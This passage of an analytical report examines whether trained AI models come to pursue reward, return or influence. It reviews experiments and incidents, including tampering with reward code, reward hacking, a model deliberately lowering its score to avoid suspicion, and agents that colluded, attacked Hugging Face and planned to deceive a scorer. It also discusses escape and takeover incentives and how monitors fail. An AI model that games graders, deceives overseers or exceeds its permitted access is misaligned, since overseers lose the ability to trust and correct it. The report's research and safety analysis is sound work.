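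The term comes from an earlier essay by the same author, *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. In that essay, a pattern of computation in a network is fit to the extent that it gains influence because of the behavior it produces. A pattern's influence is roughly how much removing it would change the model's choices across many situations.

The first target past the register is the return on a single action. Many training algorithms credit an action with the rewards that follow it, and count later rewards for less:

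Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. A return-on-the-action seeker chooses each action to maximize that action's own return.

Developers usually give a language model one reward, R, at the end of an episode. If the reward comes at step T, the return on an action at step t is γ^(T − t) × R. When γ is 1, this equals R at every step, so a return-on-the-action seeker behaves exactly like a reward-seeker and training can't favor either. When γ is 0.99 and 100 steps remain, the return is about 0.37R, and the model would gain by finishing sooner.

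The two goals also lead to different behavior when developers reward steps separately, as in MONA, the training method that judges each step by an overseer's approval. Suppose an agent writes tests and then a program that must pass them. The following numbers are this report's own.

| First step | Approval for the step | Expected reward for passing later | Episode total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tests | 0.2 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
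| Thorough tests | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |

Under MONA, the later reward doesn't count towards the return on the current action, so a model pursuing the highest return on that action writes thorough tests, while one pursuing the highest total reward writes easy ones. MONA therefore favors the model that writes thorough tests, although it could also produce a mixture of habits with neither goal.

Influence on the deployed model comes later in the causal chain. Redwood Research uses "deployment" to mean the circumstances in which developers let a model do useful work, inside or outside the company. A deployment influence-seeker wants its own patterns of thought to shape that work, and will give up reward if necessary.

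Return and influence can differ even within training. PPO, a common policy-gradient method, limits how far one update can change an action's probability, usually to about 20%. Suppose a safe action always earns just enough to reach the limit, while a gamble has a 10% chance of earning 20 times as much and otherwise earns nothing. The gamble has twice the expected return but reaches the limit only a tenth of the time. A model that maximized expected return would gamble, but training would favor a model that took the safe action. A model that wanted return only up to a cap could also do well, so the limit doesn't prove that a trained model would pursue influence.

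Redwood Research lists some stranger possibilities, such as a model that wants more reward than other attempts at the same task. In the accounts bug from the first section, the best attempt earned 1.9 against an average of 0.9, so training reinforced it with a weight of 1.0. If that attempt could sabotage the other three so that each earned −0.4, the average would fall to about 0.18 and its weight would rise to about 1.7, even though its reward stayed the same. Models with this goal might be less inclined to cooperate with one another.

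Another case is a model that thinks of itself as a helpful assistant but has learned to believe that users want whatever earns reward. Like a reward-seeker, it would hard-code test answers, but it might stop if someone convinced it that the user didn't want this. A reward-seeker would have no reason to stop. The model's goal fits the distal reading, but it is mistaken about what users want.

### Why training might favor these goals

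A model that wants reward, return or influence has a reason to do whatever it thinks training will reinforce, including passing a faulty test. A model that only wants working programs will sometimes earn less reward than that model. Goals less closely connected to reward are even more vulnerable to being trained away. Carlsmith gives the example of curiosity. Developers could put a model in a situation where following its curiosity earns little reward, and penalize it if it does so anyway.

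The same goal also serves for the maze, the sonnet and the accounts bug, which is the invariance premise again. A fitness-seeker needs little further reasoning to act on that goal, unlike a schemer. "Schemer" is Cotra's term, and Carlsmith uses it for models that seek reward during training as a way to gain power later, for themselves or for other AI systems. A schemer has to keep in mind why reward is useful and when to stop pursuing it.

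A counting argument favors schemers, because a great many long-term goals could lead a model to scheme and only a few goals are about reward itself. But Carlsmith points out that selection can overcome large numbers with few updates. If there were 2¹⁰⁰ scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, 100 updates that each halved the remaining candidates would make up the difference. This works only if training selects against schemers, for example by penalizing the time they spend on extra reasoning.

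None of this singles out the stored number as the target, but it does give some reason to distinguish that number from copies that don't affect training. Developers often log the reward in a file as well as feeding it to the training algorithm. *The behavioral selection model* considers a model whose goal is a high number in the log. As long as passing tests is the model's best way to get one, training reinforces its behavior. If the model learns to edit only the log, it achieves its goal, but training doesn't reinforce the edit because the reward fed to the algorithm is unchanged. Whether such a goal survives training therefore depends on what the model can do.

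Fitness also only partly determines a model's goals. Many current models probably never learn some reward hacks that would have been rewarded, because they never try them during training. Their behavior stays close to what they learned by imitating human text, and developers can make the intended goal prominent in that text. The selection argument gets stronger as developers do more reinforcement learning, but fitness never becomes the only factor.

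### One goal or a patchwork of habits

The main alternative to a fitness-seeker is what *The behavioral selection model* calls a kludge, a model with many narrow motives that together earn a high reward. One motive might be to write code in a style the reward model scores highly, and another to hard-code an answer when a test looks wrong.

A commenter on Redwood Research's essay objected that a general goal may not save the model enough learning to be worth having. If the goal only supplies the instruction "do well on evaluations", it summarizes just a small part of what the model has to know. The model could learn that instruction directly, perhaps more easily than by learning the goal and deriving the instruction from it.

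A toy calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose the general goal takes g bits to describe, and that for each of n kinds of task the model needs a further a bits to work out what earns reward there. A patchwork needs no general goal but spends h bits on a separate motive for each kind of task. The general goal gives the shorter description when

g < n × (h − a)

Suppose g is 100 and h is 30. If a is only 5, because the model already knows a lot about graders, the general goal is shorter once there are more than four kinds of task. If a is 28, because each kind of task still needs almost as much learning as before, the general goal is shorter only when there are more than 50 kinds. Nobody knows how to measure these quantities in a real network, and networks may not favor short descriptions in quite this sense.

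*The behavioral selection model* offers a reply that doesn't depend on description length. When a model has no habit suited to a training task but can tell what would earn reward, only a general motive leads it to act on that knowledge, so training strengthens that motive. Similarly, language models learn general patterns of text more readily than they memorize passages, because the patterns help more often.

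The same essay concedes that this may not happen often enough. Developers might use only a few kinds of reward, and a model could manage with a separate motive for each. The objection is therefore strong when the same few graders score a model repeatedly, and weaker when the model keeps facing new graders and can work out how they operate. A model could also combine the two, acting on a general interest in reward only in cases its habits don't cover.

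### Situations that separate the targets

Each situation in the table distinguishes a target from the one in the row below. The entries for return, influence and scheming follow Redwood Research's comparison most closely. Redwood Research groups the grader's score with the stored number, but here they have separate rows, with the same reasoning applied to each. The last row describes a schemer, for comparison.

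| Target | Separating situation | Predicted behavior | How far ahead it plans | How visible it is | Would seizing control serve it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test result | Hard-coded answers would pass the tests, but the reward model would mark them down and lower the total score | Hard-codes the answers | To the test run | High, since separate tests expose it | Seldom, as control of the tests is enough |
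| Grader's score | A bug lets the model overwrite the number used in training, while the tests fail and the logged reward stays low | Ignores the bug and works on the grader | To the grader's verdict | High for crude tricks, lower for persuasion | Yes, if it can then control the grader |
| Number used in training, for the whole episode | Easy tests lose approval now but raise the episode total | Writes easy tests, and would also use the bug above | To the end of the episode | High at first | Yes, if the episode is long enough |
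| Return on one action | Developers offer maximum reward for open misbehavior and will then withdraw the model | Misbehaves | To the last reward credited to the action | High at first | Hard to achieve with one action |
| Influence on the deployed model | The model could escape with a copy of itself, but would lose its place in deployment | Stays | Through deployment | Low | Yes, once it is confident of success |
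| Power for a long-term goal | The same chance to escape | Leaves if that serves the goal better | No fixed limit | Low | Yes |

The bug in the second row is useful because the test result, the logged score and the number used for the update normally agree, but here they would differ. A model that wants the tests to pass or wants a good entry in the log gains nothing from exploiting the bug. Only a model whose goal depends on the number used for the update has a direct reason to exploit it. Influence-seekers would have an indirect reason if nobody was likely to find out.

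Even so, one observation wouldn't show which target an agent pursues. An agent that cared about working programs might use the bug to keep training from changing its values, as discussed earlier.

### What the differences mean for safety

The length of the episode limits what a reward-seeker can gain by taking control. Carlsmith considers a case in which no AI takeover will be feasible for six months. A model whose episode is shorter than that would have no reason to help prepare one, and it would report another system's plans if doing so earned it reward. Redwood Research similarly sees little danger of takeover from a model that receives its reward after building a single training environment, and much more danger from one that regards its whole deployment as one episode.

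But the one-episode limit can fail in ways that depend on the exact target. If a model wants the number stored for this episode never to change, it has a reason to guard that number indefinitely. Carlsmith therefore warns developers against training methods that edit old rewards. The limit may also be an extra thing for a network to learn. Ngo and colleagues suggest that a network may find "follow instructions" simpler to represent than "follow instructions up to a particular time step", and the same could be true of "get reward" and "get reward on this episode". Training does penalize a model for giving up reward now for reward in later episodes, but only if the model gets opportunities to make that trade.

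A return-on-the-action seeker might be limited to a single step. Taking over the world in one step is close to impossible, and the model's goal would change from one action to the next. Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring, because once the model controlled the reward system, it would have to give up almost nothing to reward all the earlier actions that had helped. Even a slight tendency to return favors could make cooperation between steps work.

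How easily developers can see a model's target depends on what they can offer the model. In an honest test, they give it real control over its own training inside a sealed environment and tell it the truth about the situation. A reward-seeker should set its reward to the maximum, even if it knows that developers will then refuse to deploy it. But the test has to offer what the model wants. If a model wants training to reinforce its behavior, and developers plan to train against any misbehavior they see, it would gain nothing by misbehaving, as Carlsmith notes. It might also not believe the offer.

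An influence-seeker would decline to misbehave, because it would lose its place in the deployed model if it did. A model that behaves well in an honest test might therefore want working programs, want influence, or distrust its developers. Training the model not to fail such tests makes its good behavior even harder to interpret. Cotra argues that penalizing the misbehavior developers catch would teach Alex to wait to misbehave until it couldn't fail. Redwood Research adds that developers in a race may feel forced to choose between using a visibly misaligned model, training away the warning signs and falling behind.

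The target also affects how well models can monitor one another. A reward-seeker monitoring another copy of itself earns reward by reporting misbehavior and has no stake in the other copy's success. An influence-seeker might not report it, in case developers withdrew both copies. The target can also affect whether tests reveal what a model can do. Carlsmith imagines asking a model to break into a computer and make a blue banana appear on the screen. A reward-seeker has good reason to try its hardest, because anyone can see whether the banana is there. A schemer might fail on purpose to hide its ability.

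Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) argues that fitness-seekers do good work only where someone might check it. They would then do safety research poorly, because its quality is hard to judge, while still producing reports that look convincing. The target matters much less for this kind of harm, which could occur whether the model pursued a good score, a high stored number or a place in deployment.

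Many of these goals are at least easy to satisfy. Writing a large number into a register takes developers no effort, so they could promise a model most of the reward it wants as long as it appears to cooperate. Outsiders could make the same offer, but who can make it depends on the model's target. Anyone with access to the register could reward a model that wants a high stored number, while a model that wants a particular person's approval can get it only from that person. Redwood Research suggests training models to respond only to rewards from their developers.

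A very capable model might not behave peacefully even if its goal takes few resources to satisfy, because force might achieve that goal more reliably than people's continued cooperation. This is the long-horizon argument from the section on experimenting, and Redwood Research largely agrees with Cotra on it. Which target the model pursues matters most while people can still limit what the model can do.

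### When nobody computes a reward

After training, a coding agent may fix thousands of bugs for customers while no algorithm scores its work. It isn't obvious what a reward-seeker would do then. Developers can avoid the question by continuing to train the model on its work in deployment. Carlsmith generally assumes that they will, by sampling some of the model's interactions with users and assigning rewards to them.

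If developers don't score a task, the model's exact target matters. A goal such as making the tests pass still applies, because customers have tests too. A model that seeks influence could still lose it if developers dislike its work. For reward itself, Carlsmith distinguishes two versions of the goal. A model might want the reward that it *will* actually receive, in which case an unscored task offers it nothing, and it might even try to get the task included in training. Or it might want to act in a way that *would* earn a high reward if developers chose to score the task, in which case it would keep working as before.

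The second version doesn't specify which grader the model tries to score well on. It could be the one its developers used last year or the one they would use today. Carlsmith thinks continued training would work against a model that still aimed for a high score from an old grader, since its behavior would lose reward wherever the old and current graders scored differently. A model aiming for a high score from an old or imaginary grader would have less reason to tamper, because there would be no machine to tamper with, but it is unclear how it would behave instead.

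A model may also be unsure whether it is in training. Redwood Research distinguishes models that act as if they are in training, however strong the evidence against it, from models that weight reward by how likely they think training is. Suppose a model cares ten times as much about reward as about some other aim, and thinks there is a 1% chance that it is in training. A model of the first kind still gives reward ten times the weight of the other aim. A model of the second kind multiplies the weight of reward by 1%, which reduces it from 10 to 0.1, against 1 for the other aim, so it acts on the other aim.

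Training gives some advantage to the first kind, because the second may put in less effort when it mistakes training for deployment. This advantage could be small, though. If a model becomes more confident in deployment that training is over than it ever was during training, then training never tested how it behaves at that level of confidence.

For models of the second kind, motives that hardly affected training could determine what they do. A little concern for users might make their work better than a pure reward-seeker's, while a little interest in long-term power could make it worse. Redwood Research's later essay considers a model that sees overwhelming evidence that no reward exists, perhaps because its own work has transformed the world and it knows that its developers no longer train it. The model might still imagine that it was in training, fall back on its other motives, or start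 to reflect on what it wants. Redwood Research considers the result of that reflection highly unpredictable.

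## What do the experiments and incidents with language models show?

Researchers can't read a model's goal directly, so they infer it from what the model does and what it writes while it reasons. The evidence ranges from small training experiments to an incident in which hundreds of agents attacked a real company. Almost all of this evidence can be explained in more than one way.

### Three explanations for a hard-coded answer

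Suppose a coding agent hard-codes the expected answers for the tested inputs and leaves the accounts program broken. It may do this out of habit, because training rewarded such patches whenever a test looked hard to pass, and it now writes them in the same situation. It may believe that passing the tests is what the user wants. Or it may want a high score and have worked out that hard-coding will get one.

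A controlled experiment can distinguish between these explanations by teaching one copy of the model that graders reward hard-coding and users object to it, and teaching another copy the reverse.

| Explanation | Grader rewards hard-coding, users object | Grader penalizes hard-coding, users want it |
|---|---|---|
| Habit | Hard-codes | Hard-codes |
| Belief that the task is to pass | Stops | Hard-codes |
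| Goal of scoring well | Hard-codes | Stops |

Few studies include a control like this, so most of the evidence rules out one explanation at best.

### Editing the reward code

There is less evidence about the stored reward than about tests and graders. In 2024, Denison and co-authors ran a curriculum experiment in which some language models went on to edit their own reward code, which is reward tampering in the strict sense. Policy-gradient training can reinforce tampering only if the model sometimes tampers, and this experiment shows that language models sometimes do.

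The models' goals are harder to identify. A model that valued a high stored number would edit the code, but so would a model that habitually changed any file that kept it from passing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) cites the experiment in warning that a reward-seeker might, in the extreme case, try to seize the reward process. The paper's own experiments, like most of the later evidence, concern what models believe about graders.

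### Passing the tests

A November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and co-authors examined reward hacking that models learned in production training environments. According to Højmark and colleagues, this kind of training increases misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those in training, because models come to treat the grader's approval as a target separate from doing the task. The increase was observed, but this explanation for it is an interpretation, and models might also behave worse because they have come to see themselves as rule-breakers.

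A technique called inoculation prompting gives some support to the second reading. Developers tell the model during training that the hack is acceptable, so hacking no longer conflicts with what they seem to want. Højmark and colleagues report that this partly reduces the harmful side effects, which suggests that the model's understanding of the situation matters as well as the reward. But the evidence is mixed. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) describes work by Jose and Stastny in which documents presenting reward hacking as acceptable did not prevent wider misalignment once a model had learned to hack.

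Khursheed and colleagues tested whether a model trained not to cheat would still learn to cheat when cheating was rewarded. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on written constitutions with five rules, one of which was never to game an evaluation. This training used documents describing the rules, then example answers that followed them, and then reinforcement learning in which another model judged whether each answer complied. They then trained the model in coding environments where it could earn reward by cheating.

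One experiment measured hacking with ImpossibleBench, a set of programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions. A model can pass these tests only by violating the instructions, so every pass counts as a hack. Without constitution training, the share of hacked tasks on one part of the benchmark rose from 3% to 38%. The models with constitution training also learned to hack, and continuing to reward them for following the constitution did not reduce the hacking.

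This counts against the simplest version of the belief explanation, since the models had learned a rule against what they were doing. The pattern of transfer looks more like habit. Hacking in the original model rose only slightly on a set of text tasks, such as writing a thank-you note scored by counting words like "grateful". But the original model already hacked those tasks often, which left less room for an increase. Models with constitution training still hacked them less than the original model did, even after learning to hack code. The models could also have a goal of scoring well that applies only to coding, and Khursheed and colleagues did not test this by changing the models' beliefs about the grader.

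A parallel experiment rewarded models for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems. The original model's rate of harmful answers rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The models with constitution training had reached 60% by then, and by step 120 their rate was about the same as the original's. The written reasoning before 92% of their harmful answers included an argument that their rules did not apply, compared with only 34% for the original model. One such argument was that a homemade blade was "just a small weapon".

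The two kinds of model behaved alike but gave very different reasons, which suggests that the reasons did little to cause the behavior. Reminding the models of their constitution also did not restore their refusals. So when a model writes that a hack is what the developers really wanted, it may be justifying something it would have done anyway.

Cheating is also common in large commercial models. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks in June 2026 and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code containing details of the expected answer.

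METR was trying to estimate the model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The estimate depended on how METR counted the cheating.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
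| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not reliable |

The top row measures success roughly as the task designers meant it, and the bottom row measures whether the model got a pass. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measure of the model's ability.

These results are weaker evidence about the model's goal. METR's definition of cheating covers both exploiting bugs in the evaluation and using strategies that the task forbids. A model that exploits a bug might think that any way of passing is allowed, but this misunderstanding is less likely when the model breaks an explicit rule. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat, as we would expect if models cheat because they think it is allowed. In other experiments, letting a model give up on a task, or telling it not to exploit its environment, greatly reduced this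 kind of behavior but did not eliminate it. Misunderstanding therefore probably accounts for some of the cheating, and habit or a goal of scoring well for the rest.

Redwood Research adds that a schemer might also hack during training so that training doesn't remove its real goal. METR's testing focused on what GPT-5.6 Sol could do, not on why it cheated. As a condition of METR's access, OpenAI reviewed the report and could have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. METR says the review didn't lead it to change any of its conclusions.

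### Reasoning about how a grader will judge

Models that write out their reasoning sometimes mention graders without prompting. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) call this metagaming, meaning reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the scenario. According to OpenAI, metagaming increased during part of the reinforcement learning that made o3 and newer models more capable. The increase appeared in safety evaluations, capability evaluations and games.

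Højmark and colleagues give examples from o3 checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training, before it had any safety training. In one, the user asked for an odd number, but attached data showed that a grader rewarded even ones, and the model ignored the user's request. In another, the model added irrelevant code because a hidden grading file checked for it. These examples were selected, but on evaluations designed to bring out this behavior, two checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and acted to satisfy the grader in 39–42%. Some transcripts must therefore contain the action without the reasoning.

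Other companies' models show similar signs. Højmark and colleagues report that early snapshots of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 speculated about what a grader would check. They also describe a Claude Mythos model that gained unauthorized access to the correct answers and then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". That model seems to have been aiming for a score that would survive an inspection, not simply the highest one.

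*Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that the rate at which models noticed they were being evaluated rose from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. Covert harmful behavior increased when researchers suppressed this awareness and decreased when they strengthened it. Some good behavior in tests therefore depends on the model's belief that it is being evaluated. Habit alone does not easily explain this unless the habit is specific to situations that look like tests.

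The amount of metagaming also varies by task. Models reason a good deal about hidden tests when told to fix the bugs in a codebase, but hardly at all on very simple coding tasks. They may have a goal of scoring well that only some situations activate, or they may have learned to think about hidden tests as part of fixing bugs.

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* also describes models that find a way to interpret the situation so that a clearly misaligned action is what the developers wanted. The models go through "incredible feats of mental gymnastics" to reach this interpretation, much like the models that argued a blade was only a small weapon, so this is weaker support for the belief explanation than it first appears.

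In a debate around the LessWrong post *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, one side argues that Anthropic's Opus seems to obey an overpowering urge rather than pursue a goal. This side says that if Opus had a goal, even that of making a foolish judge think the user was satisfied, it should change its behavior when it learns that the behavior doesn't serve that goal, but that it is nearly impossible to get Opus to do so. The other side replies that models do adapt to what they believe the grader wants, and cites the experiment by Højmark and colleagues as more rigorous evidence.

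### Changing what the model believes about the grader

That experiment comes closest to the control in the first table. Højmark and colleagues, of Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of the same model on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership valued honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. Both copies then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor.

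The experimenters put the claims into training documents because a model that read them in a prompt might not believe them, or might recognize that it was being tested. Some models did recognize the test in earlier attempts. One chose the users' preference over the grader's because it thought graders would reward that choice.

The o3 checkpoints broke the promise less often when they believed that the leadership wanted the task finished. If promise-breaking were only a habit, the two copies would have broken the promise equally often, and a model that followed its developers' wishes would have broken it more often when it believed that the leadership wanted the task finished.

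| Checkpoint | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Each percentage comes from about 300 attempts. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before the documents, so they did not teach it to break promises. Learning that the grader rewarded honesty largely stopped it from doing so. The early checkpoint broke the promise less often after either set of documents than before, perhaps because both sets drew attention to honesty.

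Højmark and colleagues also tested preferences with no moral content, such as which kind of quotation marks to use in code. They averaged the results over 14 coding evaluations and measured the difference between the two copies in log-odds:

gap = log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₂ / (1 − p₂)]

where p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which the two copies do the same thing. For the promise-breaking rates in the table, this gives about 0.7 early in training and 4.2 late. On the coding evaluations, the average gap also rose during training when the grader's preferences conflicted with someone else's. When the documents set two other parties against each other, such as users and developers, it stayed flat or changed comparatively little. So the models weren't just becoming more responsive to whatever the documents said.

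Training a model to reward hack had a similar effect. When the experimenters applied the method to gpt-oss-120b, the unmodified model shifted towards the grader's preferences by an average of 33 percentage points, and a version trained to reward hack shifted by 86. A habit of cheating on tests can't alone explain this, because it wouldn't make the model more sensitive to new beliefs about what graders like. Khursheed and colleagues found narrower transfer, but this doesn't contradict the result, since they used a smaller model, trained it differently and measured how often it hacked rather than how it responded to beliefs.

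The method can't show whether a model values the score or the stored number, because believing that a grader rewards honesty changes the expected score and the expected stored number together. A model might also want the grader's approval only as a means to something else, and Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking broadly enough to include this. The method also doesn't fully rule out the belief explanation, because a model could take the grader as better evidence of what its developers really want than statements by their leadership. Researchers could test this with documents saying that the grader is faulty and that the developers plan to ignore its scores.

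These o3 checkpoints differ from the o3 that OpenAI released. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, a related study, reports that the released o3 scored lower than the late checkpoint and suggests that safety training may be the reason. But reasoning about reward also increased when models received more capability training after safety training.

It is also unclear whether the late checkpoint had plans beyond its current task. *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* expresses doubt that it was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it could not yet manage long tasks. The kind of honest test described in the previous section would be one way to check. But almost any conversation about reward led this model to reason at length about what the testers wanted it to think they wanted, and such reasoning can justify nearly any answer.

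### A toy model of how reward-seeking could grow

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to increase with more training because following the grader works in many environments. A toy model posted on LessWrong turns this idea into mathematics. It sorts a model's attempts at a task into those in which it reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. The expected reward in one environment is then

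R = p × s + (1 − p) × l

where p is the probability of reward-seeking reasoning, s is the average reward when the model reasons this way, and l, the "local skill", is the average reward when it doesn't. Training can raise all three, and progress in one environment can carry over to others.

The main result is that reward-seeking can lose with few environments and win with many. This requires it to start with an advantage (s is greater than l) and to carry over to new environments at least as well as local skill does. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the training must be before it wins. Simulations with up to 10,000 different environments gave the same general pattern.

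A simplified case, with numbers chosen for this report, shows how sharp the change can be. Suppose s stays at 0.9, while l starts at 0.5 and the model has to learn it separately in each of N environments. All the environments share one p, which starts at 0.1%. In each round of policy-gradient training, the log-odds of p rise in proportion to N × p(1 − p)(s − l), and the log-odds of l rise in proportion to (1 − p) × l(1 − l). Reward-seeking therefore has to take over before local skill, l, reaches s.

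| Number of environments | Highest p before local skill catches up |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 0.12% |
| 500 | 0.8% |
| 600 | almost 100% |

The switch comes at about 570 environments. If p started at 1%, fewer than 60 would be enough. So developers who saw little reward-seeking in a moderately varied training run could get a lot of it after adding only a few more kinds of task.

This depends entirely on reward-seeking having an advantage. One commenter objected that if reasoning about reward only works by drawing on the local skill in each environment, training would not favor it. A model that infers that a grader rewards valid proofs still has to write the proof. The same commenter thought the toy model should include how much training each skill takes. If local skills take a lot of training and reward-seeking achieves the same result with little, reward-seeking should win out however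 rare it is at first.

Another objection was that other abilities, as well as reward-seeking, can carry over to many environments. Arithmetic carries over well, for example, and it isn't a goal about reward. Varied training might strengthen harmless general reasoning without giving reward-seeking any advantage.

The toy model also doesn't distinguish between different links. Its creator told a commenter that it makes no claim about whether the AI considers what the grader wants, what will change its own parameters or what number is in a certain memory location. The toy model could therefore explain why the o3 checkpoints came to care more about graders, but not whether they care about the score or the register. Its creator also calls several of its assumptions unrealistic, such as sorting every attempt into two kinds, and suggests testing it on small language models in which researchers could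 measure or even set each quantity.

### What the agents wanted in the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was evaluating agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must use a specified weakness to break into a program and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with Redwood Research, examined about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning.

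ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its tasks are impossible to complete as specified, and the agents that started to communicate had usually received one of these. ExploitGym thus accidentally gave agents the kind of task that ImpossibleBench creates deliberately, in which they cannot achieve the intended outcome but might still get a passing score.

Within hours, some agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without breaking into anything. But they believed that a scorer would read their transcripts and fail any agent that had obtained its flag improperly. They spent days looking for ways to deceive this scorer, and METR judges that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's setup did not check how agents had obtained their flags, so they could have passed by submitting them.

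The mistake is informative because the agents believed in a grader that differed from the real one, as o3 did in the experiment with invented documents, and they acted according to that belief. A simple habit of submitting whatever matches the expected answer would have led them to submit the flags on the first day. Instead they made elaborate plans around a check that did not exist, which suggests that passing the evaluation was guiding what they did.

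METR used AI agents to label the reasons given by 100 of the agents that joined during the busiest hour. Most had several.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution to the task, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
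| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For about 60%, the main motive was to understand the scorer, and for about 30% it was to find solutions or other agents' records. METR warns that these two motives were often hard to tell apart and that it didn't have time to inspect the labels carefully. GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the incident, assigned the labels, and METR found that this model often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. The labels also rely on the agents' stated reasons, which can be a poor guide to what caused their behavior.

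The belief explanation, at least in its simple form, fits the evidence here poorly. METR found no cases in which agents decided that the attack was an intended part of the task, although it searched only 10 to 30 transcripts for this. Many agents wrote that the attack was out of scope. One reasoned that it should continue because the task was impossible and its peers were already taking part. Only three to six agents in the whole set considered alerting a human, and none tried.

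One of the investigators gave a personal view of the incident on the blog Planned Obsolescence. A reader responding to a post there suggested that the agents were simply trying very hard to complete the task, and that hiding information and influencing the evaluator became useful ways to do it. This fits the agents' persistence. But many of them were confident that their task was impossible, so completing it can only have meant getting a pass. If they understood the task that way, trying to complete it is hard to distinguish from trying to score well.

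Some agents did things that a pure reward-seeker would not. They volunteered for experiments that could ruin their own chance of passing but might teach the others about the scorer. Some of them had little to lose, because they believed they had already spoiled their records by seeing the flag, and one wrote that its own utility was "maybe already near zero". Another agent abandoned an experiment after estimating that the risk to its own result outweighed the benefit. But many agents shared discoveries even though they gained nothing by it, and METR saw little sign of agents using others' work without contributing.

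This could mean that the agents wanted the whole group to pass. It could also be a habit, since one OpenAI researcher said that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain cases. METR's inquiry did not cover how the behavior arose in training, so we can't tell from it which explanation is right.

The incident is little evidence of whether the agents valued the stored reward, because it happened during an evaluation, where a pass would not have updated them, and they tried to corrupt the scorer and the information it would receive. When the agents planned to falsify their transcripts, their stated aim in every case METR saw was to deceive the automated scorer, not people. They showed no interest in altering their written reasoning, even though it would have given them away to anyone who read it. METR suggests that they may have learned not to worry about this because OpenAI tries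 not to train on models' reasoning.

A rerun in a sealed environment could test the explanations. Developers could give two groups of agents an impossible task and credibly tell the first group that honestly reporting the task as impossible would earn a full score. They could tell the second group that the operators wanted such a report but the scorer would fail it. Agents that wanted to score well would report honestly only in the first group. Agents that had misunderstood what the operators wanted would report honestly in both groups, and agents acting from habit would keep trying to cheat in both.
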